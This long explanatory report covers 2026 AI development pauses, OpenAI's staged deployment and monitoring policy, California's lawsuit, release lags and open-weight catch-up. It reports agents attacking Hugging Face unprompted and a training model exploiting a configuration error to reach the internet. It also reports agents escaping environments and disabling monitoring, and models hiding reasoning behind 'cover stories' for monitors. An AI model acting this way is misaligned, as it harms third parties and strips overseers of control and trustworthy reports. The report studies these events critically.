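On 20 July, the day it traced the attack to its own agents, OpenAI published its account of the long-running model. It had paused internal use of the model after unwanted behaviour, but by the time the account appeared it had restored limited internal use, as Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*. The model's persistence let it work on hard mathematics for long periods, but also gave it more chances to do things its users had not wanted. Persistence also mattered in the Hugging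 Face attack, where agents kept trying tasks that seemed impossible and took greater risks as they went on.

OpenAI dealt more strictly with the model behind the attack. It quarantined the parameters and delayed its large training runs.

Two and a half weeks later, the company had another reason for caution. Tests of Astra, which was still in development, showed large advances in programming and hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. A model reaches this level if it can do either of two things without human help:

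- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when someone has given it only a general goal

Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI paused all internal work with it that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests.

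On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while the company studied smaller ones for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI started the large run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also sets a new rule that monitors must cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is a false alarm.

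This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Companies racing their competitors have a reason to avoid using that extra computing power, which may help explain why internal tests were monitored less before.

In the same month, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. An environment is a simulated workplace in which a model practises tasks. Both companies had paused parts of their development work but kept selling the models they had already released.

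### Astra reaches the Critical level, and another pause follows

OpenAI formally designated Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level on 1 September. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for models at that level, and OpenAI had already imposed many of them as a precaution on 7 August. The designation did not forbid a release, and Astra began to reach customers on 3 September.

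On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and this time it also stopped running them internally. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as resuming both "training and internal inference" on 1 October. (Inference means running a model after or between rounds of training.) The wording covers only OpenAI's own use, so customers could presumably keep using Astra while parts of OpenAI could not use its frontier models.

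During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws, escaped from closed environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it resumed training. The company concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. This conclusion doesn't rule out more difficult routes, which a capable model can also use.

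Before the pause ended, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A headline in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes the same explanation to OpenAI. In Anthropic's April decision on Mythos Preview, by contrast, the main concern was what outsiders might do with the model. A good filter on users' requests would not have solved OpenAI's problem, because a model that exceeds its task can cause harm even when the user is an honest customer or one of the developer's own staff.

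GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale on 17 November, so the public waited only weeks longer than planned for an improved Astra. OpenAI says its new requirements slow the pace of releases. They probably do, but outsiders would struggle to tell from the release dates, since Astra, GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra all launched within eleven weeks.

### The policy of 18 November

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The table also draws on the August monitoring rule and ITHome's Chinese-language report on the policy (2026).

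| Stage | What the model may reach | What it needs to move on | What OpenAI monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research (training and testing) | Closed environments; no live internet during frontier training | Evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, adequate safeguards, a safety review | Reasoning and actions in all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
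| Internal deployment (practical work by staff) | More of the internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories, internal infrastructure | A fresh evaluation of the model and its safeguards, another safety review | All uses with tools, especially attempts to get around security limits, leaks of data, and sensitive information going to unauthorised destinations |
| External deployment | What customers connect it to, such as their own computers through the coding agent Codex | Nothing further; this is the last stage | Most settings |

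The evidence required depends on what can go wrong. During research, OpenAI cannot yet be confident that a model will behave well, so it relies on isolation and monitoring. An employee's assistant has to read messages and change code, which it could not do in isolation, so the company must rely much more on the model's own good behaviour. The first of the two reviews is therefore the more consequential for OpenAI itself, because a mistake there gives an untrustworthy model access to the company's code and conversations.

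Monitoring supports this only if someone can act on it quickly. OpenAI has built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command, ITHome reports. Under the August rule, the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff could then take another 30 minutes to judge it. The new system speeds up the shutdown itself, but nearly an hour could still pass before someone gives the command.

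OpenAI now includes safety cases among its requirements. These are structured arguments of a kind long used in aviation and nuclear power, as *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* points out. In its guidelines of 29 September, seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had called safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that AI companies would find it hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Those guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They recommended, for example, that developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, since this weakens the test as evidence, and set a level at which it blocks further progress.

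Everyone who decides whether a model moves to the next stage works for OpenAI or sits on its foundation's board. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review a decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee may oversee it. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership can reject the group's advice. OpenAI's policy therefore sets a procedure but leaves OpenAI, which wants to release the model, to judge how much evidence is enough.

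### More safeguards inside the company

Internal versions used to carry the fewest safeguards. The 2025 framework did not require safeguards for a High-level model until deployment, and companies kept test versions that never refused requests. In the July tests, OpenAI likewise switched off protections that customers' copies had, because it wanted to know what its models could do. It also had less reason to worry about users, since its own researchers had set the tasks.

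That arrangement makes sense if the danger comes from the people using the model. In July, the agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, so knowing and trusting the researchers was no protection. A model that may act beyond its instructions needs the most supervision early in its development, when it is still inside the company and its developer knows least about it.

The November policy follows this reasoning. OpenAI's frontier models get less access to the internet in training than they will have on a customer's computer, and the company promises to monitor every internal use with tools but only most external ones. OpenAI had already recognised the danger in writing before July, so it was mainly the company's response that changed after the attack. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, counts severe harm from the "development, storage, use, or deployment"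 of its models as a risk to manage.

The reversal applies more to containment and monitoring than to refusals. Testers still need helpful-only models, so an internal version may remain the least likely to refuse to help with an attack while also being the most closely monitored.

### California sues

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that it knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. According to the complaint, roughly 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face over about two and a half days. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

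Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent briefly reaching a forbidden website could count the same as the intrusion into Hugging Face.

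California claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning that its conduct harms or endangers a considerable number of people. Neither claim is made directly under SB 53, the state's new AI law. California argues that the possible damage to businesses, institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI could answer that developers learn which safeguards a model needs by testing it, but that would not justify the weak supervision of these tests.

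Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count violations differently, for example by each misleading statement. An order to change OpenAI's practices would matter much more, because it could turn the company's voluntary safeguards into legal duties.

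OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the big AI developers have found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards and the company's cooperation with Bonta's office. Anthropic's breaches support his point that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI. But his reply doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI ignored warnings before the attack, and the company conceded in its own report that it missed some. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

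### Which claims outsiders have confirmed

The attack itself is well documented. Hugging Face investigated its own systems, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behavior. OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore leaves out the May warnings and most of the week in which the agents moved through OpenAI's own network. Public information about those events comes mainly from OpenAI and CrowdStrike, a security firm that OpenAI brought in to validate its understanding of what happened (OpenAI, 2026).

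Outsiders have confirmed much less of what OpenAI says about its new protections. In October METR and Redwood reported several new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards in actual use, but they had not verified the fixes.

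The account of the September pause and the repairs made during it also comes from OpenAI. The company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and they could check parts of this against their own records. No outsider has published a check of whether a model passed or failed one of the November safety reviews. The assessors now working inside OpenAI could provide one for some models, but they have not yet reported.

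## How far internal models are ahead and how fast the lead spreads

The release lag is the time from a model's first internal use until a given outside group can use it. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the developer's best internal model and the best model that group can use. A company that releases every model after six weeks has a constant lag, but its gap doubles if its models start to improve twice as fast. A gap can also exist without any lag. In June 2026, Anthropic's researchers were using Fable 5 to automate much of their own work, as Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* points out, while the model's safeguards stopped customers from using it for frontier AI development.

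### Dates for five models

In this table, documented dates come from the developer or its partner, reported dates come from the press, and inferred dates are worked out from other facts. Cells are empty where no reliable date exists.

| Model | Earliest known internal use | First partner access | Public release | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (inferred from the end of training) | 7 February 2023 at the latest, through Bing (documented) | 14 March 2023 (documented) | 160–190 to partner access, then 35 |
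| o1 | November 2023 (Q* reported, its link to o1 inferred) | | 12 September 2024 (documented) | 287–316 in all |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (documented) | 7 April 2026 at the latest (documented) | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 (documented) | 42 to partner access, then 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 26 June 2026 (documented) | 9 July 2026 (documented) | 13 from partners to public |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 at the latest (documented) | 3 September 2026 (documented) | | At least 27 to partner access |

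Only Mythos Preview has a documented first day of general staff use. GPT-4's count starts at the end of training, when the model was still far from a product, and o1's starts with a press report about a research project, so both are closer to upper limits. Astra's count is closer to a lower limit because it starts on 7 August, when OpenAI paused part of its internal work with the model, so that work had already begun. OpenAI planned to open Astra to paying users within days of 3 September, but that doesn't establish the actual release date.

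The lags in the table seem to shrink from most of a year to a few weeks. The decrease is probably partly real, but it also comes from the different starting points. Mythos Preview's 105 days would be longer by an unknown amount if counted from the end of pre-training. The final step also involves a different model, since the public never got Mythos Preview itself, only a later model of the same class.

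In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released one version of that model in June 2024 and another in October. Even his account therefore leaves a gap of anywhere from two to nine months between training and release, depending on which version he meant and which end of his range is right.

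### What a lag is worth in ability

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score among released models has been rising by about 15 points a year. This allows a rough conversion:

capability gap ≈ rate of progress × release lag

At 15 points a year, a six-week lag produces a gap of 15 × 42/365, or about 1.7 points, and a seven-month lag produces a gap of 15 × 7/12, or about 8.8 points. If progress inside the company is twice as fast, the same lags produce twice the gap.

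| Lag | Gap at 15 points a year | Gap at 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks (Mythos Preview, staff to partners) | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 105 days (Mythos Preview to Fable 5) | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| 7 months (GPT-4) | 8.8 | 17.5 |

At the doubled rate, a company that cut its lag from seven months to three and a half would leave its customers about as far behind as before.

On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.4 scored 156.1 and GPT-5.5, which followed 49 days later, scored 158.2. The formula predicts a rise of 2.0 points over that interval, close to the actual 2.1. It is less accurate over the longer interval from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, where it predicts a rise of 10.6 points and the actual rise was 8.2. Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 is 155.4 to 165.8, so a gap of 1.7 points is too small to detect reliably with the index.

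The case for using the higher rate comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Overall, METR estimates about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025 and considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with wide uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

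METR says the factor of two could be too high because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, on which models may improve faster than on other work, and because progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Readers can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that the details would give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

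Including unreleased models also changes the estimated rate of progress. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in its system card for Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure by including models that were not yet on sale. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can still describe 2026 as a single jump at Mythos, with ordinary progress before and after it. An outsider who multiplies the lag by the rate of progress in public releases will therefore underestimate the gap when progress is speeding up.

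The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant during the lag. If the rate rises evenly from 15 to 30 points a year over a six-month lag, it averages 22.5 and the gap is about 11 points, while using the starting rate would give only 7.5. The formula also assumes smooth progress, but models arrive in steps. The gap is near zero on the day a company releases its best model and jumps when employees can use the next one.

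It also assumes that the public eventually gets the same model that the staff had, which isn't always true. The version of OpenAI's o3 released in April 2025 did worse on a hard puzzle test than the internal one, and a source told The Information that OpenAI had to "dumb down" the model for chat, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*. A single score can also hide a large lead in one field. A model two points ahead overall might be far ahead in mathematics or hacking, which matter more to the dispute over release than the average does.

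### Are companies holding models back for longer?

In 2026, after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview but before Fable 5 went on sale, Buck Shlegeris wrote that AI companies release models fairly soon after training and testing them. He considered Mythos Preview only a partial exception, because Anthropic published test results about a month after internal use began (the documented interval is six weeks). So researchers outside the company knew roughly what the model could do, even though they couldn't use it.

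He estimates that all the private information at a frontier company would be worth about as much to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The company staff he asked gave similar figures. He cares most about inside knowledge of safety training and counts early knowledge of a model's abilities as secondary, so the estimate doesn't measure the capability gap. The same access would presumably be worth more to most outsiders, who are less well connected than he is.

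By November, however, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had told Axios that their unreleased models surpass every released system in mathematics, science and AI research, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The employees spoke anonymously, and METR and OpenAI itself provide stronger evidence.

METR's report lists three unreleased Anthropic models under code names. Training ended in July for Model 2, in August or September for Model 3, and in September or October for Model 4. When METR published the report on 5 November, at least 97 days had passed since Model 2's training ended. Four days later, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which may be one of the three models. If they are Model 2, the wait from the end of training to release was 101 to 131 days, which would not be unusual compared with the wait for Mythos Preview.

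In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with their best internal model as without AI, about double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the figures very weak evidence. Finishing individual tasks 12 times faster also may not speed up research by as much, because staff may still have to wait for experiments.

OpenAI published a more direct measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by log-perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. Lower scores are better. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of e⁻⁰·⁹¹, or 40%, and the recent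 model gave it 47%.

OpenAI's published perplexity series includes an internal model that is better than GPT-6.2, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The data therefore confirm that in November OpenAI had a stronger pretrained model than the ones it sold, but they do not show how much more useful that model is. Perplexity leaves out everything developers add after pre-training. It improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although reasoning made OpenAI's models far more capable over that period. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 base model directly only because it had OpenAI's test data and split text into tokens the same way. MAI-2 scored 0.819, about level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind researchers also object that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

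OpenAI's curve falls steeply in 2026, but Pachocki's explanation differs from METR's account of Anthropic. He mainly credits long-term research and investment in computing power and gives automation a smaller role, though he says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. This may reflect a real difference between the two companies. Whatever the cause, faster progress means a larger capability gap for the same time lag.

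Shlegeris and the November reports can both be right, because they describe different dates and partly different models. His claim fits the spring of 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March and GPT-5.5 in April. He also expected a reversal if one company's models sped up its research enough to put it clearly ahead. METR found the speed-up, but nobody has shown that Anthropic held models back because it felt its lead was safe. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons.

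Another reason lags can look short while companies withhold their best models is that an average release lag includes only models with a release date. A model that is never released is left out, however strong it is. METR's list contains an Anthropic model from 2022 that was still unreleased four years later, and the research model behind the Hugging Face attack was never meant for customers.

Some employees of AI companies work mainly with public models rather than models a generation ahead. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says many of its staff use GPT-6.2 Sol, a public model, as their default for both technical and other work. A large research model can be expensive, slow or awkward to use, and most tasks don't need it. The lead is therefore probably greatest in teams that use the strongest models for research, and small or absent elsewhere.

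### Mathematics from models outsiders cannot use

Published proofs are one of the few ways outsiders can judge unreleased models, because a reader can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Former medallists graded the proofs for OpenAI. The contest's own graders did not, but they gave a Google system the same score. OpenAI published the proofs, but mathematicians had to trust the company about the conditions under which the model had worked. OpenAI said it would not release a model that good at mathematics for several months.

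Fifteen months later, the work had moved from contest problems to research. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. If that is right, a modest improvement in prediction brought a sudden jump in mathematical ability, which is the kind of case where the smooth formula fails. Thezvi accepts the account but doubts that the lower log-perplexity caused the jump, because the models were also improving in many other ways.

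The third case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he began serious work on it on 6 October and had the key idea on 15 November.

Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of a file, but people must check that the statement correctly expresses the famous problem and that no step assumes what it should prove. A reviewer, Sutherland, compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that they address the hypothesis as already defined in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library. He found that the proof uses only the three basic assumptions normal in Lean proofs. Several proof checkers developed independently of Lean also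 accepted the proof. Five files exceeded a limit on the number of steps but passed after he raised it.

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof as correct the day after the announcement. They checked an inert copy so that no hidden code in the original files could interfere. This verification is far stronger than that of the olympiad result or of those of the 722 manuscripts that have no Lean proof. But nobody has published a version that people can read. The machine-written draft runs to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge admits he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the Clay Mathematics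 Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, also requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years.

The identity of the model that produced the proof is less certain. Alpöge's announcement did not name a version of Claude, while Exame calls the model a research version. If customers could not use that version, the proof is evidence of a capability gap in mathematics, but it doesn't show when the model was built or how large the gap is. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether Mythos 5.2, which approved customers could use by then, would have proved the same result with the same guidance and computing budget.

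Alpöge gave Claude considerable guidance. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method depends on a calculus step that whole numbers don't allow. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge says he replaced that step with a series of transformations, and Claude determined how many the proof needed. He also says Claude far outpaced him near the end. A less expert user might have made no progress with the same model.

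A proof like this shows that a model, with some help, reached a given level at least once, but not how often the model fails. In mathematics, where Lean can reject failed proofs automatically, a system that is right once in a thousand attempts can still be extremely valuable. An employee who asks the same model to plan a product launch has no such checker and would have to reject the bad plans herself. The results are therefore good evidence of a lead in tasks with clear answers, including much of programming and some AI research, but at best weak evidence of a lead in general ability. A list of successes is more informative when the developer also publishes how many problems it tried.

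### How long open-weight models take to catch up

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall it after release, so releasing it is the last step in a process that starts with internal use.

Estimates of the time this takes range from three months to ten:

- Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 ECI points, according to Epoch AI. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI was three months and about 7 points.
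- On benchmarks whose questions are private, the lag is roughly 8 to 10 months. On public benchmarks it is 4 to 6.
- On cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute's estimate is 4 to 7 months.

The estimates of 8 to 10 and 4 to 6 months come from comparing individual scores on 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, the lag is the time between a closed model first passing a certain score, such as 60%, and an open-weight model doing the same. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these thresholds on 12 September 2024 and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The lag was at its shortest around then and has grown since.

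The estimates probably disagree mainly because some use public tests and others use private ones. Developers can train a model on published questions, or on similar ones, so that it scores well without the broader ability the test is meant to measure. If developers of open-weight models do this more, public benchmarks make their models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch's index combines many benchmarks, including public ones, which would explain why its four-month estimate is closer to the public figure.

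Private tests can err in the other direction and overstate the lag. To keep their questions secret, some testers run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and a faulty setup there can lower the score. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to pass early by luck. The true lag on these tests may therefore be somewhat shorter than 8 to 10 months. The cyber estimate covers only one field, and a developer that concentrates on programming can be closer to the frontier there than in other fields.

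By the gap formula, a four-month lag at 15 points a year should produce a gap of 5 points, but Epoch's average is 8. One reason is that the best score rises in steps, which affect the lag and the gap differently. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier with 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was still 1.9 points behind it. Those points count toward the gap but not the lag. At launch, Kimi K2.6 was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, the best released model in Epoch's data. The gap grew to 7.8 points three days later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro.

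Epoch revised its scale between its two estimates, so the rise from 7 to 8 points doesn't show that open-weight models are falling behind. o3 and GPT-5 were 5.8 points apart in the earlier data and are 2.7 points apart in the later data. The lags in months are easier to compare, but a one-month difference is small for averages over so few leading models.

All these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's release, so the lag from first internal use is longer. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview 105 days before Fable 5 reached the public. If open-weight models then take four months to catch up, an equivalent would arrive in early October 2026, about seven and a half months after first internal use. If they take 8 to 10 months, it would arrive between February and April 2027. These dates are illustrations more than forecasts, because they are based on past averages and this step was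 unusually large.

Shlegeris thinks OpenAI had o1's reasoning ability for ten months before releasing it. If so, the ability took about 14 months to get from OpenAI's first results to a model that anyone could download, and open-weight developers took only the last four of those months to reproduce it.

### How copying speeds the spread

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, helps rivals catch up faster. In programming, a rival can collect an agent's finished answers and the steps it took to reach them, such as which files it opened and how it fixed a failed test. The rival can then train on these examples instead of working out how to produce the skill from scratch, which usually takes many failed experiments and a lot of computing power.

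Shlegeris thinks developers of open-weight models have probably relied substantially on this. If so, the measured lag understates how far behind they are in research. A developer that is four months behind in scores might need much longer to reach the same level on its own, and its progress would slow if the models it copies stopped coming out.

Outsiders can't distil a model, meaning train another model on its answers, without access to those answers. Keeping a model internal therefore delays distillation as well as ordinary use by outsiders. A partner preview opens the model to a few known organisations, whose traffic the developer can watch. Public release lets far more people collect answers, which is one reason Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 also covered suspected distillation. A filter can't easily stop a rival that spreads its questions over many accounts and makes each question look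 like ordinary work.

The developer can also distil its own model. In 2024 Anthropic announced Claude 3.5 Opus but never released it. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reports a claim by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that Anthropic had finished Opus and used it to write training data and score answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Bloomberg had reported that the timetable for Opus had slipped, and Anthropic's reasons for not releasing it remain disputed. If SemiAnalysis is right, some of Opus's ability reached the public through Sonnet, and rivals could then collect Sonnet's answers.

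## Whether the strongest models should be released, and to whom

On 24 November 2026, a week after OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their newest models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people who knew about the internal debates, some of them outside the two companies. They described arguments over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all.

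### What Axios's sources said

The sources told Mills that rapid advances in mathematics, science, hacking and AI research had made the unreleased models difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the monitors. If true, this would be serious, because OpenAI's monitors depend on reading that reasoning.

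So many sources describe the debate that it almost certainly exists, but the report is much weaker evidence about the models. Mills names no model as too dangerous and gives no test records, so a reader can't tell whether a model escaped its sandbox once in a thousand attempts or every time. "Many employees" could mean a few dozen people at companies that employ thousands, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Still, the account is plausible because of public events. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and its agents had been able to switch off monitoring.

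Some insiders told Mills that the control problem is fixable, although the headline describes the models as too powerful to "ever" release. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April but was able to sell a model of the same class in June, once it had filters against misuse. A model that deceives its developer needs a different remedy, and the sources say researchers have not found one.

Neither company has announced that it will restrict its next models to internal use. Exame (2026) reports that OpenAI began offering a conversational version of GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT the day before the report appeared, though that system is not one of the unreleased models under debate.

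OpenAI's spokesperson replied to Axios that models may come out more slowly under the company's new safety rules. Anthropic's spokesperson said of internal-only use, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and that it might hold back even if that hurt the company. In the replies Axios printed, neither spokesperson denied that there was a debate or addressed the claim about hidden reasoning.

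### Defenders first, the public later

Anthropic has done the most to put this position into practice, through Project Glasswing. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that models able to find critical software flaws at large scale can secure important systems but also increase the risk to hospitals and the power grid. Giving defenders access first allows time for repairs without permanently denying the public the model.

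Delaying a release can shrink a developer's lead over its competitors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a personal blog post, reports that Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". According to the blog post, Anthropic is also holding some newer models back from general release until its misuse classifiers improve.

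The argument for giving defenders the model first fits cybersecurity better than biology. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to its users, but nobody can make people immune to a newly designed pathogen in a few weeks. In biology, public release would have to wait until the safeguards were good enough, however long defenders had had the model. Choosing trustworthy users also does little to stop a model from exceeding its instructions. The first partners are banks, cloud providers and infrastructure companies, so a model that exceeded its instructions would do so inside some of the most sensitive systems in the world.

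### Prompt and broad release

OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* argues for wide access. OpenAI believes the future is safer if power is widely distributed, so that more of the world can help build resilience to AI's risks. A small water utility that would never be chosen as a partner can then use the same tools as a large bank. Millions of users will also try things that no testing team thought of, and people who have used a model can judge claims about AI for themselves.

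In a related argument on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that commercial competition gives users more choice and helps prevent power from concentrating in one organisation, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

These texts argue more for broad access than for fast release. In *Our principles*, OpenAI expects periods when it must work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further, and it can imagine having to trade off some of the empowerment it promises. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra fits that exception. The case for prompt release is stronger for a hosted product, which the developer can withdraw, than for an open-weight model.

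Broad release distributes less power than one might expect from the number of users. Employees who can use the next version of a model without filters or message limits have an advantage over customers who get the current version with both. To reduce this advantage, a company would have to release models soon after its staff start using them, when it knows least about their faults.

### Internal use, with narrow products for everyone else

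Some of the people Mills interviewed would keep the strongest models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science, mathematics and other fields. Mills doesn't name these people, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has adopted this as its general policy.

Suppose a drug company wants a molecule that attaches to a certain protein. Under this arrangement, it would describe the protein, the developer would run the model on its own servers, and the company would get back a few candidate molecules to test. The company could not ask the model for a poison, and a competitor could not collect enough answers to train a copy. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts reached the public in a similar way, since nobody outside OpenAI could use the model that produced them. Anthropic's code scanner, Claude Security, is a commercial example.

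The arrangement works best when the customer can check the result. A laboratory can test a molecule and Lean can check a proof, but a city government that buys a ten-year transport plan cannot easily tell whether the plan is good. Software is somewhere in between, because a program can pass every test and still contain a hidden weakness. If the model is deceptive, the customer has to find that weakness without having examined the model.

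Keeping a model internal does not reduce dangers that arise inside the company, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The developer would also decide which diseases, companies and mathematical problems its best model works on, whereas public release leaves that choice to users.

### A private lead and concentrated power

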